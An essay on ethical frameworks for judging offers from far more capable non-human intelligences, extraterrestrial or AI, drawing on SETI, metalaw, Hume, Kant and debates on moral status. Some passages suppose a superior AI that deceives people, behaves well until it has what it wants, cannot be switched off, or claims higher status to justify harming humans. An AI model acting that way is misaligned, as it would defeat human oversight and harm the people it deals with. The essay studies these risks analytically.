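# Ethical frameworks for dealing with superior non-human intelligences, prepared before contact

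## The question and where it comes from

Ethical frameworks for dealing with superior non-human intelligences are attempts to work out, before any contact, how people should treat a party far more capable than themselves and how they should judge its proposals. That party could be either intelligent extraterrestrials or an artificial intelligence that surpasses its makers. Philosophers, lawyers, astronomers and AI researchers have each written about parts of the subject. Much of it comes down to how people should answer an offer from the more capable party when they cannot check everything in it.

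One reason to prepare before contact is that people reason badly when they feel threatened. The theologian Peters, in *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, expects that humans who meet aliens will first want to know whether they are in danger, and won't be able to discuss ethics rationally until they feel safe. Bohlander (2022), a law professor who has served as an international judge, gives another reason in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI) and Human Law*. Many people see nothing to prepare for because they assume that any aliens would be either too powerful to resist or kind by nature, and Bohlander thinks neither assumption is safe.

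### What the terms mean

Peters sorts extraterrestrials into inferior, peer and superior, and describes the superior ones as more intelligent than humans and more advanced in science and technology. He ranks them by rational intelligence because everyone he can find in the discussion does, though he concedes that one could rank civilisations by their capacity for love instead. For artificial minds, *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) defines superintelligence as an intellect that exceeds human capacities in almost all meaningful fields. Both definitions concern ability, so a superior non-human intelligence is one that can do far more than people can across most kinds of intellectual work. It is the stronger party in any dealings with humans.

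Contact is the first exchange with such an intelligence, or the first confirmed knowledge of it, that makes dealings with it possible. Contact with extraterrestrials would probably have a clear date, but contact with a superior AI may not, since engineers improve AI systems gradually and people already talk to them every day.

An offer is a proposal to give something, with or without asking for something in return, that the other side may refuse. This includes gifts but excludes demands backed by force, because the other side cannot realistically refuse them.

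A framework has two parts: principles for judging a proposal and a procedure for deciding on it. "No bargain may sell people into slavery" is a principle. "The United Nations General Assembly must approve any reply by a two-thirds vote" would be a procedure. Without a procedure, people might agree about what was wrong with a proposal but have nobody with authority to reject it. They would also need principles to decide how to vote.

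### Three cases

Nobody has ever observed intelligent beings, biological or artificial, from beyond Earth (extraterrestrial intelligence, or ETI). The scientific search for them (SETI) consists largely of listening for radio signals that nature cannot produce. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports on one such search, which has pointed the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope at more than 70,000 stars. It picked up about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. If a search of *n* stars detects nothing, one can be 95% confident that the share of stars with a detectable transmitter is below roughly 3/*n*. Margot applies a more exact version of this rule and concludes that, within 20,000 light years, fewer than about one star in 16,000 has a transmitter that his search would have detected. This limit covers only powerful transmitters that beam towards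 Earth all the time, so civilisations that are quiet or signal only occasionally could be more common.

By September 2026 the US Defense Department had published 447 files on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official term for UFOs), and the latest batch contains no confirmation of extraterrestrial life, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files*. Hundreds of sightings remain unexplained. The department's own investigators have found no verifiable evidence that any of them involved alien beings or technology, Brown (2026) reports in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*.

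If an extraterrestrial intelligence 1,000 light years away sent an offer by radio, asking a question and receiving the answer would take 2,000 years. The offer would more or less have to arrive with all its terms included, because there would be no chance to ask for clarification.

Advanced AI is different because people are building it now. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that is at least as able as humans at most tasks and can pursue long-term goals by itself. Superintelligence lies beyond AGI, and Chesterman still called it hypothetical at the start of 2026. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from the AI developer Anthropic's internal data that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to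 the use of AI in building AI, although Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Corporations belong here for another reason, which is that legislatures and courts have spent centuries deciding what they may do and who pays when they do harm. No other powerful non-human agent has a comparable record. A large corporation can own more than any individual and outlive all its founders, but it is not a superior mind, and people do whatever thinking it does. Chesterman also points out where the comparison fails. A corporation's decisions can be traced to human managers and shareholders, while an AI system may act in ways that its creators cannot follow. An extraterrestrial civilisation would include no humans at all.

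### Moral status and legal personhood

Moral status and legal personhood are easily confused. Moral status is the degree to which a being matters morally for its own sake, while legal personhood is a position in a legal system. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) uses the jurist John Chipman Gray's classic definition of a legal person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Legal personhood usually includes the right to own property and the capacity to sue and be sued.

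Chimpanzees have moral status but not legal personhood. Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to torment one, and most legal systems require humane treatment of animals while letting people buy and sell them. When an American group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, asked courts to free two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, the judges acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused. As Chesterman recounts, they reasoned that only a being that can bear duties can hold rights. Critics answered that infants are legal persons even though they bear no duties.

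A business corporation is the reverse case. In the United States it has constitutional rights, including free speech and due process, yet few people think that dissolving a company wrongs the company itself, as distinct from its workers, owners and creditors. A minority of theorists do regard corporations as moral persons. Solum makes the general point that neither kind of right entails the other, although the facts that support one may also bear on the other.

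Chesterman explains the gap by pointing to two reasons lawmakers have for creating legal persons. One is convenience, since a single body can then sign contracts and pay damages. The other is moral worth. People dealing with a stronger party would therefore have to decide separately whether to give it legal standing and whether they owe it moral consideration. They could owe a visiting extraterrestrial decent treatment before any court had accepted that it could sign a contract. A parliament could also let an AI system own property and be sued without anyone believing that the system can suffer.

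### Where the ideas came from

Space lawyers were the first to raise the question of how to deal with non-human intelligences. In November 1955 Andrew Haley, a Washington lawyer who represented the American Rocket Society, asked its annual meeting what law would govern relations with other intelligent beings. The following year, at an astronautical congress in Rome, he called his answer metalaw, meaning rules for dealings between all intelligent beings. Time reported his view that "we must treat them as they desire to be treated". *Making Outer Space Legal* (Radulescu, 2025) reads Haley's argument as also being about satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced satellite programmes in the summer of 1955. The United States wanted its satellites to be free to pass over other countries, which was impossible if each state's sovereignty extended upwards without limit.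 Haley argued that space had to be open to use for the benefit of all mankind and to the detriment of no other intelligent creature, and that national sovereignty therefore had to stop somewhere.

Radio astronomers came to the subject with a more immediate worry about what to do if one of their searches succeeded. Their first declaration of principles dates from 1989, and *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning et al., 2025) traces its later revisions. Legal writing on AI began in earnest in the 1990s. In 1992, Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, the person who manages property for someone else's benefit, though he acknowledged that the question was only theoretical given the programs of the time. The earliest hint of the subject he knew of was a footnote in Christopher Stone's 1972 article on whether trees should have standing in court, where Stone wondered whether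 his argument might extend to computers. In a 1987 book, Stone asked whether a robot should have standing and discussed the criminal liability of AIs.

None of this has produced an agreed framework. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), scientists should not reply to a confirmed signal until international consultations have taken place, but the declaration leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement. It also sets no standard for judging the terms of any proposal the signal might contain. The astronomers' declarations have no legal force, as Bohlander noted of the earlier ones. Chesterman describes efforts to build global institutions for AI as "halting, at best".

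Anyone who wants a framework has to build it from work done for other purposes. Philosophers have studied when a deal exploits the person who accepts it, and economists have studied trade in which one side knows much more than the other. Historians have documented treaties between unequal societies. Company law and the law of consent are also relevant, as is the literature on precommitment, which means binding oneself now to a rule for a later decision.

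### The reactor offer

The hope that a superior intelligence might solve humanity's material problems is almost as old as SETI. Peters quotes the radio astronomer Frank Drake, a founder of the field, who listed "cheap energy", advances in medicine and help against poverty among the possible benefits of discovering another civilisation. Peters regards this hope as a myth in which science comes down from the sky to save people. He notes that the same scientists who expect evolution elsewhere to run as it did on Earth should expect hostility at least as often as help.

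Drake's list leaves out what humanity might have to give in return. Bohlander asks what humanity would be willing to trade for admission to a "Galactic Club" of civilisations, if membership gave access to technology that could end the problems of energy, food, climate and poverty. Durham University's *Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence and Human Law* (2023), an announcement of the book he went on to write, adds that the terms of entry might violate ethical and legal values that people fought for over centuries.

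An invented illustration, the reactor offer, gives the problem a definite form. No one has received such a proposal.

> A far more capable entity offers humanity working designs for cheap, clean power for everyone. In return, it asks only that people run one program on Earth's computers for a hundred years. No human can fully read the program.

The entity could be an extraterrestrial civilisation or an advanced AI. People can check much of what they would gain, because engineers could build one reactor and measure its output. They have no similar way to check what they would give in return. The term is also longer than nearly all human lives, so almost everyone who agreed to the bargain would die before it ended.

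The offer raises these questions:

- Does the ability to design such a reactor show anything about the entity's wisdom, or about its intentions towards people?
- Are there rules that bind both sides whatever kind of beings they are, and who would have the standing to lay them down?
- Against which baseline (the situation used for comparison) should people measure the offer? They might compare it with the world as it is, or with a world in which the entity had simply handed over the designs. Could a bargain that leaves everybody better off still exploit them?
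- The entity knows what the program does and the humans do not. What should they infer from the fact that it proposes this exchange and not some other?
- Who could accept on behalf of humanity, including people not yet born? Are there things that nobody may sign away, however good the price?
- How have bargains turned out when one human society was far stronger than the other, and how much of that history carries over?
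- Once the reactors are running, what would hold either side to its word? If people came to distrust the program in the fortieth year, would they be entitled to switch it off, and would they be able to?
- Would the entity need to be a legal person for the agreement to count as a contract, and does the long experience with corporations help to answer that?
- Which of these matters could people settle now, before any offer exists, and which have to wait until they can see the terms?

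## What superior ability does and does not imply

A working reactor design would show that its designer knew a great deal of physics. People might also conclude that the designer is wise, that it means them well, or that its interests count for more than theirs. Each of those conclusions needs its own argument, because "superior" can mean several things.

### Five senses of "superior"

One party is superior to another in knowledge if it understands more about the world, and in speed if it reaches the same results sooner. It is superior in power if it can get its way when the other resists. Wisdom is good judgement about what is worth pursuing and what is worth giving up for it. Moral status is how much a being matters for its own sake and, unlike the others, isn't an ability.

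Knowledge, speed and power usually reinforce one another. A mind that worked a thousand times faster than a human one could do eighty years of research in about a month, and research yields tools and weapons. But an intelligence can be superior in one of these and not in another. A civilisation 1,000 light years away might know far more than people do but have no power over them except by persuading them through its messages.

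We have good reason to expect extraterrestrials to be ahead of humans in both knowledge and power. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that humans have had radio for only about a century, a tiny span on the timescale of evolution. Any other civilisation has therefore probably had its technology for much longer, and one that can cross interstellar space can already do something that humans can't. Baum and colleagues infer that contact would probably go the way the extraterrestrials wanted. People would then need to know what the extraterrestrials wanted, but knowledge and power reveal little about that, just as a person's training in chemistry reveals little about whether they will make medicines or nerve gas.

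Being morally good is also different from having high moral status. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, distinguishes improving someone's moral dispositions, for example by making them more empathetic, from raising their status, which would entitle them to better treatment. A saint and a swindler have the same right not to be killed for their organs. An intelligence could therefore be kinder than any human without having higher moral status, and one with higher status might not be kind.

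### Would a more able party be kind?

Much writing about SETI assumes that an advanced civilisation would be altruistic. The most careful argument for this is based on survival. A civilisation that can signal between the stars can probably also build weapons that would destroy it. Civilisations that can't control their aggression will tend to destroy themselves early, so those that last long enough for anyone to meet will have outgrown it. Baum and colleagues give this as one reason to expect cooperation.

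The argument supports only restraint between parties that can destroy each other, which needn't extend to outsiders who pose no danger. A state may keep the peace among its own citizens for generations while it wages colonial wars abroad. A civilisation that leaves others alone also isn't necessarily generous.

Baum and colleagues develop another argument from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen extraterrestrials even though simple estimates suggest they should have spread across the galaxy. One possible solution is that rapid expansion exhausts a civilisation's resources and makes it collapse. The surviving civilisations would then be those that use resources sustainably, and they would have less reason to take Earth's. There are serious exceptions, because a civilisation might have collapsed, recovered and started expanding again. Another might expand as fast as it could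 sustain, and it would probably use up Earth's resources and destroy humanity if people got in its way.

Biology gives little support to the assumption that superior intelligence brings altruism. Animals commonly make sacrifices for their offspring and other relatives, and many exchange favours with partners who return them, but they rarely help unrelated strangers with no prospect of a return. Humans do so more than most species, but their intelligence doesn't explain when they do it. Many people who hear of stranded whales today rush to save them, while for most of history people would have come for the meat. Human brains haven't changed in that time. People now know more about whales, but they also have enough to eat and live in a culture that admires such rescues. A species descended from solitary hunters might develop physics without developing a culture like that.

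These considerations hardly apply to an AI, which has no hunting ancestors and no history of surviving its own weapons. Its aims would depend on how its makers built and trained it, and greater ability would not by itself correct a mistake they made about those aims.

Bohlander denies that a species must become ethical as it becomes rational. Peters makes the same separation in a grid with ability on one axis and attitude on the other. He calls a civilisation "salvific" if it is helpful enough to save humans from their self-destructive habits.

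| | Hostile | Peaceful | Salvific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior | | Possible | |
| Peer | Possible | Possible | |
| Superior | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In Peters's table, only the row for superior beings has every box filled, so learning that a civilisation is superior rules out none of the three attitudes. The row for inferior beings is less convincing. Peters leaves out hostile inferiors because he assumes that Earth's military power would keep them peaceful, but they might still be hostile even if they were unable to hurt humans. He says people should accept a salvific civilisation's gifts with gratitude, which is reasonable if they can recognise one, but a hostile civilisation could also describe itself as salvific.

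Baum and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of contact by their effect on humanity. The beneficial ones include simply discovering that others exist, conversations about mathematics and science, advice on avoiding catastrophe, and practical help with hunger or disease. They suspect that alien physics would be easier to use on Earth than alien ideas about social problems. They also count an attack that humans repel as beneficial, since people could then study the attackers' technology. Contact would be roughly neutral if the extraterrestrials stayed hidden, or were dull or a nuisance. A galactic club might, for example, set entry requirements that humans couldn't meet. The harmful outcomes include conquest and enslavement, but also accidents such as a new disease, an invasive species, a computer virus or a physics experiment that goes wrong. The harmful scenarios form the longest list,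 but Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities and warn readers not to infer from its length that harm is likely.

Visitors who mean well could still harm humans by accident, for example by carrying a fatal infection. Entirely unselfish extraterrestrials might even harm humans on purpose. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation universalist if it values something, such as life, equally wherever it occurs. Such a civilisation has no bias against humans, yet it might calculate that Earth's resources would support more life if humans weren't using them. It might also see a fast-growing humanity as a danger to other civilisations and destroy it while that was still easy. Some people have reasoned similarly about their own species, arguing that Earth's ecosystems would be better off with far fewer humans or none. So even proof that an intelligence was impartially benevolent would not show that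 it would treat humans well.

### Would a more able being matter more?

Most people believe that humans count for more than other animals, and when pressed for a reason they usually cite mental abilities, such as self-consciousness or the capacity to act on reasons. If such abilities make humans count for more than chimpanzees, a being with still greater abilities might count for more than humans. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explores this possibility through imaginary "supra-persons", whose genetically enhanced minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. His reasoning extends to other superior beings only if they have some moral status to begin with. For an AI, we would have to settle whether it has experiences or interests of its own.

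According to the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), a being's status rises only when others come to owe it a kind of consideration they did not owe it before, so better treatment alone would not raise it. If scientists gave chimpanzees the autonomy and practical reasoning of adult humans, and if those capacities are the basis of human rights, the chimpanzees would acquire those rights and their status would rise.

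McMahan looks for the difference between persons and supra-persons in how many others must be saved to justify killing one. Few people think that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the stakes. Suppose everyone agreed that it is permissible only if nothing else would save about a thousand other people from wrongful killing. McMahan finds it plausible enough that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would also justify it. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

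McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and can enjoy greater well-being, which makes the example harder to interpret. A rescuer who saves a child before a ninety-year-old may think only that the child has more to lose, and still regard the two as equal in status. McMahan's numbers could likewise reflect a difference in how much each being has to lose, rather than a difference in status.

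The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects the idea of a higher moral status than personhood. As Agar explains, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, which a being crosses once it can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does. Doing these things better does not raise its status. People already differ widely in their ability to reason, and hardly anyone would give the cleverer ones stronger rights. An enhanced person would therefore have the same moral status as any other person. This view is appealing largely because crossing the threshold changes how others should treat a being. Once it can respond to reasons, they should argue with it instead of merely managing it, and they can hold it responsible. It is hard to see what comparable change would follow from reasoning even better.

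The philosopher Thomas Douglas answered by distinguishing strong thresholds from weak ones. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability affects status, while above a weak one, very large improvements could affect it but moderate ones do not. If all the differences ever observed among human persons count as moderate, human equality is compatible with either kind of threshold. Agar, who adopts the distinction, compares a weak threshold to the entry test at a language school. Students in the intermediate class may differ a good deal in their Spanish, but one who improves enough will move up to the advanced class. The distinction answers Buchanan's logical point without showing that any class above persons exists.

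McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same capacities wouldn't confer a higher moral status. But he replies that enhancement could produce new capacities, much as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from the development of simpler ones in animals. A supra-person might have a kind of free will that many philosophers deny humans possess. It might also experience other people's mental states directly while thinking about them from its own point of view, which would make it better equipped than humans to act morally. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing. Buchanan grants that a failure to imagine a higher status doesn't make the idea incoherent, but he won't find it convincing until somebody describes the higher threshold.

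The disagreement persists because people want to believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank above animals. Differences in ability help to explain the ranking but also threaten the equality. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that no principle reconciles the two beliefs, because large differences in status depend on how far a being lies from the threshold, not on the threshold itself. If that is right, a being very far above the threshold would be a natural candidate for higher status.

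One can also doubt that the word "status" adds anything. Saying that a rock has no moral status may just mean that nobody can hurt it. Humans would still suffer and die in the same ways after a superior being arrived, so whatever made it wrong to hurt them before would still make it wrong. This doesn't guarantee humans an equal claim to scarce help, because a being with more to lose could have a stronger one.

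Agar thinks that moral statuses higher than ours probably exist and that humans should dread them. Most people would accept sacrificing a person to avert a catastrophe but not to gain benefits, which is why doctors may not perform lethal experiments on one patient to find a cure for others. This protection would survive the arrival of a superior being if people have it because they can reason, but not if they have it because nobody involved has a higher status. Agar prefers the second explanation, because researchers already perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys for the benefit of human patients. That evidence doesn't decide between the two explanations, because monkeys lack the kind of reasoning that makes a being a person in Buchanan's sense and so would go unprotected on either one.

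In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) points out another weakness in the analogy with animals. Agar assumes that superior beings would treat people only in morally justified ways, yet he predicts the results from how humans actually treat animals, which is often badly. If morality required humans to compensate animals properly, the existence of humans might not leave animals worse off. Douglas adds that the value of the superior beings' own lives could outweigh even an uncompensated harm. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals, and doubts that adding them would be wrong, even though the animals would suffer for it. This argument concerns whether to create superior beings, so it matters to people who build AI. It offers little to the humans who would be harmed, and it doesn't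 apply to extraterrestrials, whom nobody on Earth decided to create.

Agar argues that people should defer to a superior party that sincerely judges itself to have a higher moral status than persons. If some form of reasoning raises a being above persons, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, and would already have the higher status. Persons therefore can't describe it and have to rely on those who can, just as Agar accepts from mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1 although it still strikes him as absurd. He expects superior minds to find a status above persons because people already recognise three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and because practical reasoning can improve without limit. He considers this better evidence than SETI has for life elsewhere, where the only starting point is one inhabited planet.

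Three levels are thin evidence for a fourth, especially when those who drew up the ranking placed themselves at the top. The comparison with mathematics is weak too. A student can check each step of the proof that 0.999… equals 1, and the mathematician gains nothing if the student believes it, whereas a party that announces its own higher status may gain a great deal from being believed. McMahan writes that the belief that nobody could rank above humans "looks suspiciously like a product of self-interest", and the same suspicion applies to a stronger party that ranks itself above them. Agar's condition of sincerity doesn't solve the problem, because the weaker party may be unable to verify it and sincere judges can be biased. The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume gives an example in *Of Justice*, where he observes that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians tempted Europeans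 to imagine that they stood above them as humans stand above animals. The Europeans' ships and guns gave them a real advantage in power, but their conclusion about status was false.

### Would a much stronger party owe people justice?

Hume made that remark while arguing that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he means mainly the rules about property and promises. He tests his claim by imagining conditions in which those rules would serve no purpose. Nobody needs property in something like air, since there is more than enough for everyone. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will keep them alive, no matter who owned it.

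He then considers a case without rough equality of power, in which creatures who can reason live among humans but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thinks people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice. The creatures would have to give up whatever humans wanted, and would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it.

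Hume wrote from the viewpoint of the stronger party. If humans are the weaker creatures he describes, then under his account an intelligence with nothing to fear from them could take anything they had without acting unjustly. Cruelty to humans would still be a moral failing, but it would not violate their rights, because they would have none.

How a superior intelligence treated us would then depend on its kindness, and Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, concludes that even human kindness is not enough to protect the vulnerable. Hume uses "humanity" to mean a disinterested preference for the well-being of others, which people feel when they share in another's suffering or happiness. Zagorac argues that people can feel it for any creature that feels, but act on it mainly for those close to them, and not reliably even then. Hume admires people who help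 strangers, but he treats help as a duty only in particular cases, such as a father's care for his children. A non-human intelligence might not share in human feelings at all.

The same problem affects every theory that explains justice as mutual advantage. In such a theory, the rules of justice are terms that each party accepts because it does better with them than without them. Suppose that a stronger party could seize something worth *T*, that resistance would cost it *R*, and that it would gain *G* by dealing fairly. It has a self-interested reason to deal fairly only if

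*G* > *T* − *R*.

If seizure without resistance yields the stronger side 100 (*T*) and fair dealing yields 60 (*G*), fair dealing is better for it as long as resistance would reduce the yield from seizure by more than 40. If the weaker side can reduce it by only 5, seizure yields 95 and fair dealing still yields 60. These theories therefore stop protecting people when they most need it, which is the vulnerability objection. A defender can reply, as Hume would, that justice isn't the whole of morality, but that again leaves the weak dependent on kindness.

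*Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume* (Limongi, 2025) describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's objection to the whole social contract tradition, from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to John Rawls in the twentieth. She objects that these theories begin with an agreement between equals and so leave out animals, people with severe disabilities and countries without resources. Nussbaum thinks Hume shares the fault, although he rejected the idea of a social contract.

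Limongi defends Hume by reading him as describing how far a working system of justice extends at a given time, with boundaries that can widen. He calls men's domination of women a severe tyranny, and he thinks women commonly break it. She also argues from his theory of sympathy that any creature living among humans would make them feel its resentment to some degree. This reading is fairer to Hume, who himself says that justice spreads as separate societies find it useful to deal with one another. Even on this reading, justice helps the weaker party only where the stronger one has sympathy or finds the dealings useful.

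Hume's conditions are also extreme, since his creatures can't resist at all. People who can withhold something the stronger party wants are in a better position, and in some economic models even a purely selfish stronger party does better by trading than by taking.

Followers of Immanuel Kant try to avoid the problem by basing justice on the capacity to reason. Kant held that one must always treat a person as an end and never merely as a means, whether or not the person can retaliate. Humans and a rational extraterrestrial would owe each other this respect, but the extraterrestrial might regard human reasoning as humans regard a chimpanzee's. Peters warns that if people tie dignity to intelligence and then meet something more intelligent, "we hang ourselves on our own gallows". They couldn't even appeal to equality to justify freeing themselves from alien masters. His warning holds only if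 dignity keeps rising with intelligence. It doesn't keep rising if Buchanan is right that a being has full status once it can act on reasons and answer for what it does. The Kantian defence of the weak therefore depends on the strong version of Buchanan's threshold.

Nussbaum's alternative is the capabilities approach, which starts from what a creature needs to live a full life of its kind. For humans this includes health, bodily safety and attachments to others. Nobody has to be strong or clever to have a claim to these things, so humans would keep their claim however limited their minds looked to a superior being. Conflicts are harder to resolve, because a being with vastly greater capacities might need vastly more to flourish, and someone would have to decide how to divide what both sides needed. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum would protect humans from the worst outcomes, as long as the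 stronger party accepted the guarantee.

Kant and Nussbaum both give weaker parties grounds for saying that a stronger party wrongs them when it takes what they need. These grounds would matter to a stronger party that wanted to act rightly and was unsure what it owed, but they would not restrain one that didn't care.

### What this means for weighing an offer

An entity's superior ability is evidence that it can deliver what it offers. If it understands physics better than any human, it is more likely to have designed a reactor correctly, but also more likely to succeed if it intends harm. Evidence about its intentions has to come from its conduct, above all from times when it could have harmed people without any loss to itself and didn't. This evidence is never conclusive, because a patient entity may behave well until it has what it wants. People would have reason to test even a gift from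 a proven friend, because friends can cause accidents and an entity that cares about everyone may still decide against human interests.

The other side might ask people to accept a loss, arguing that it matters more than they do. People can accept that this could be true, ask for reasons they can check, and treat the claim as unproven until they get them. Even if the claim were true, it would not give the other side a right to command. Similarly, a patient may trust a surgeon's judgement about an operation without letting the surgeon decide who should have the patient's kidneys.

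A much stronger party might make an offer instead of taking what it wants because it needs something that people can only give willingly, because resistance would do it too much harm, or because it has moral standards of its own. It may also be trying to get by deception what it can't get by force. The reason affects how long people could expect decent treatment. A party that needs their help may lose interest once it has had it, and one that fears their resistance will stop being careful if they can no longer resist. Before accepting an offer, people should therefore work out whether they could still refuse the next demand. If they could not, even a generous bargain would bring them closer to the position of Hume's creatures.

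## Rules proposed for all intelligent beings

A stronger party that wanted to treat humans justly would still have to know what justice requires between such different beings. Existing law offers little help, as it was written for humans. In *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, Freitas (1977) concluded that US law would class an extraterrestrial visitor as an animal, because the accepted definition covered any non-human living being that can move at will. Since the 1950s, a few lawyers have tried to find rules that any intelligent being would have reason to accept. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Bostrom (2024) suggests that such rules may already exist among beings far more powerful than humans, and that newcomers should respect them.

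### Haley's rule

Many cultures have a version of the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes examples from Aristotle, the Bible, the Talmud and the Hindu Mahabharata. The rule works fairly well among humans because they need and fear much the same things, so anyone who dislikes being hungry can guess that a neighbour dislikes it too.

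Haley thought the Golden Rule would fail between different kinds of being. A human host might offer a visitor warmth, water and oxygen, and any of these could kill a creature from a cold world with a different chemistry. In his 1956 paper, which Radulescu quotes, Haley warned that treating others as we would like to be treated "might mean their destruction". He therefore proposed that each side treat the other as the other wishes to be treated.

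Haley mostly imagined humans as the visitors. He compared the inhabitants of other worlds with the peoples of the Americas, whom some Spanish jurists had defended against the conquistadors by appealing to natural law. These are principles that hold regardless of what any government decrees. He also argued that explorers may land on an inhabited world only if they know that landing will injure neither side and the inhabitants have invited them. He thought it would be better to destroy mankind than to break these conditions.

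A superior civilisation that kept to Haley's conditions would be a safe neighbour, since it would stay away until humans invited it. But humans would also have to follow Haley's rule in how they treat the other side, which could be dangerous. An early critic, S. W. Greenwood, asked what an astronaut should do if an alien wanted him to hand over his vehicle, equipment and crew. Taken literally, the rule requires him to comply, because the more a party wants, the more it is entitled to.

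Freitas reports Greenwood's criticism and also quotes George Robinson of McGill University, who asked who would decide what counts as harm. Humans would use human standards, but leaving the decision to the aliens alone would give humans no say. In practice, explorers also have to interact with another species to learn what it wants, and that contact may already do damage.

### Fasan's eleven rules

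The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan tried to give metalaw a firmer basis in his 1970 book *Relations with Alien Intelligences*. He started from Kant's categorical imperative, which permits an act only if one could want everyone to act on the same principle. Murder fails this test because a murderer who wanted everyone to murder would invite his own death. Fasan combined the imperative with the biological claim that living things survive by building order inside themselves, and so constantly resist entropy, the tendency of things to become disordered.

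His rules apply to beings that are alive in this sense and have intelligence, consciousness, free will, empathy and at least some will to live. The two sides must also be able to detect each other, and they must exist or act in three-dimensional space. By a "race" Fasan means a whole intelligent species. In paraphrase, the rules are:

1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No race has to obey a rule if obeying it would amount to suicide.
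3. All intelligent races have, in principle, equal rights and equal value.
4. Every race has the right to self-determination.
5. Races must avoid acts that harm another race.
6. Every race is entitled to its own living space.
7. Every race may defend itself against harmful acts by another.
8. Preserving one race takes priority over developing another.
9. A race that causes damage must make it good.
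10. Races must keep their agreements and treaties.
11. Helping another race is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

Freitas presents all eleven of Fasan's rules in descending order of importance, but in his own text, quoted in Bohlander's *Metalaw*, Fasan ranks the later ones less strictly. He puts the ban on impossible demands first because a duty to do the impossible would defy logic. Self-preservation comes second, as the most basic instinct of life, followed by equality, self-determination and the avoidance of harm. Fasan notes that the rule against harm is the first on the list to give one race a real duty towards another, and he introduces the rules that follow from it as equally valid.

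Under this ranking, self-preservation outranks the duty to keep treaties, so either party, including the stronger one, could abandon an agreement that threatened its existence. Helping others is an ethical matter rather than a legal duty, so a civilisation that could cure every human disease would break no law by choosing not to.

Fasan derives self-determination from the rule of equality, on the ground that nobody may rule an equal. He argues that a race's will to live prevents it from regarding itself as inferior, and that Kant's categorical imperative forbids it to regard itself as superior, because every other race could then do the same. Neither step is convincing, so he has assumed equality more than he has proved it. A creature can want very much to live and still believe that others matter more. A superior race could also avoid Kant's objection by proposing that races rank by ability,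 a principle that everyone could follow without contradiction.

Freitas rejected this part of the theory for a similar reason. Kant divided creatures into the rational and the non-rational, and Freitas thinks this leaves no room for beings as far above humans as humans are above bees. He kept only the part about entropy. In his version, living beings should act to minimise the total disorder of the universe. Their first duty is therefore not to destroy, their second is to preserve what exists, and their third is to create. Beings that embody more order have greater rights and responsibilities. Under what he calls the Rule of Submission, a race should willingly submit to what a more ordered race does to it if the information gained exceeds the disorder suffered.

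Humans would be unwise to accept that rule, because the stronger party would probably do the calculation. Staying alive would also break the rule if it counts total disorder. Living things create order inside themselves by giving off heat and waste, and this adds more disorder to their surroundings than they remove from their own bodies. One of Freitas's smaller rules is more useful and doesn't depend on the physics. It says that a civilisation that makes contact should never give the other side objects or information that may harm it, whether as weapons or as well-meant gifts.

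### Could anyone follow these rules?

Bohlander doubts that Kant would have accepted Haley's rule, since Kant denied that his imperative amounted to the ordinary Golden Rule. But Bohlander mainly objects that when two parties follow Haley's rule, their claims can cancel each other out.

He adapts an example from Patricia Sterns, who writes on space law. Humans and an extraterrestrial ally win a war together. The ally customarily enslaves and eats the defeated, and it will be deeply offended if the humans don't join in. Under Haley's rule, the humans must treat the ally as it wishes, so they must take part. But the ally must also treat the humans as they wish, so it must not ask them to. Each side can cite the rule against the other, and the rule doesn't determine which should give way.

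Bohlander states the objection too broadly, as if it applied whenever the two sides want different things. If each species wants its own kind of air in its own quarters, both can have it, so the problem arises only when their wishes concern the same act. His example also omits the wishes of the defeated, who are intelligent beings too and presumably do not want to be eaten. Including them weakens Haley's position further, because the humans then owe opposite things to their ally and to its prisoners. Fasan's rules handle this case better, since eating prisoners harms another race and the ally doesn't need to do it to survive.

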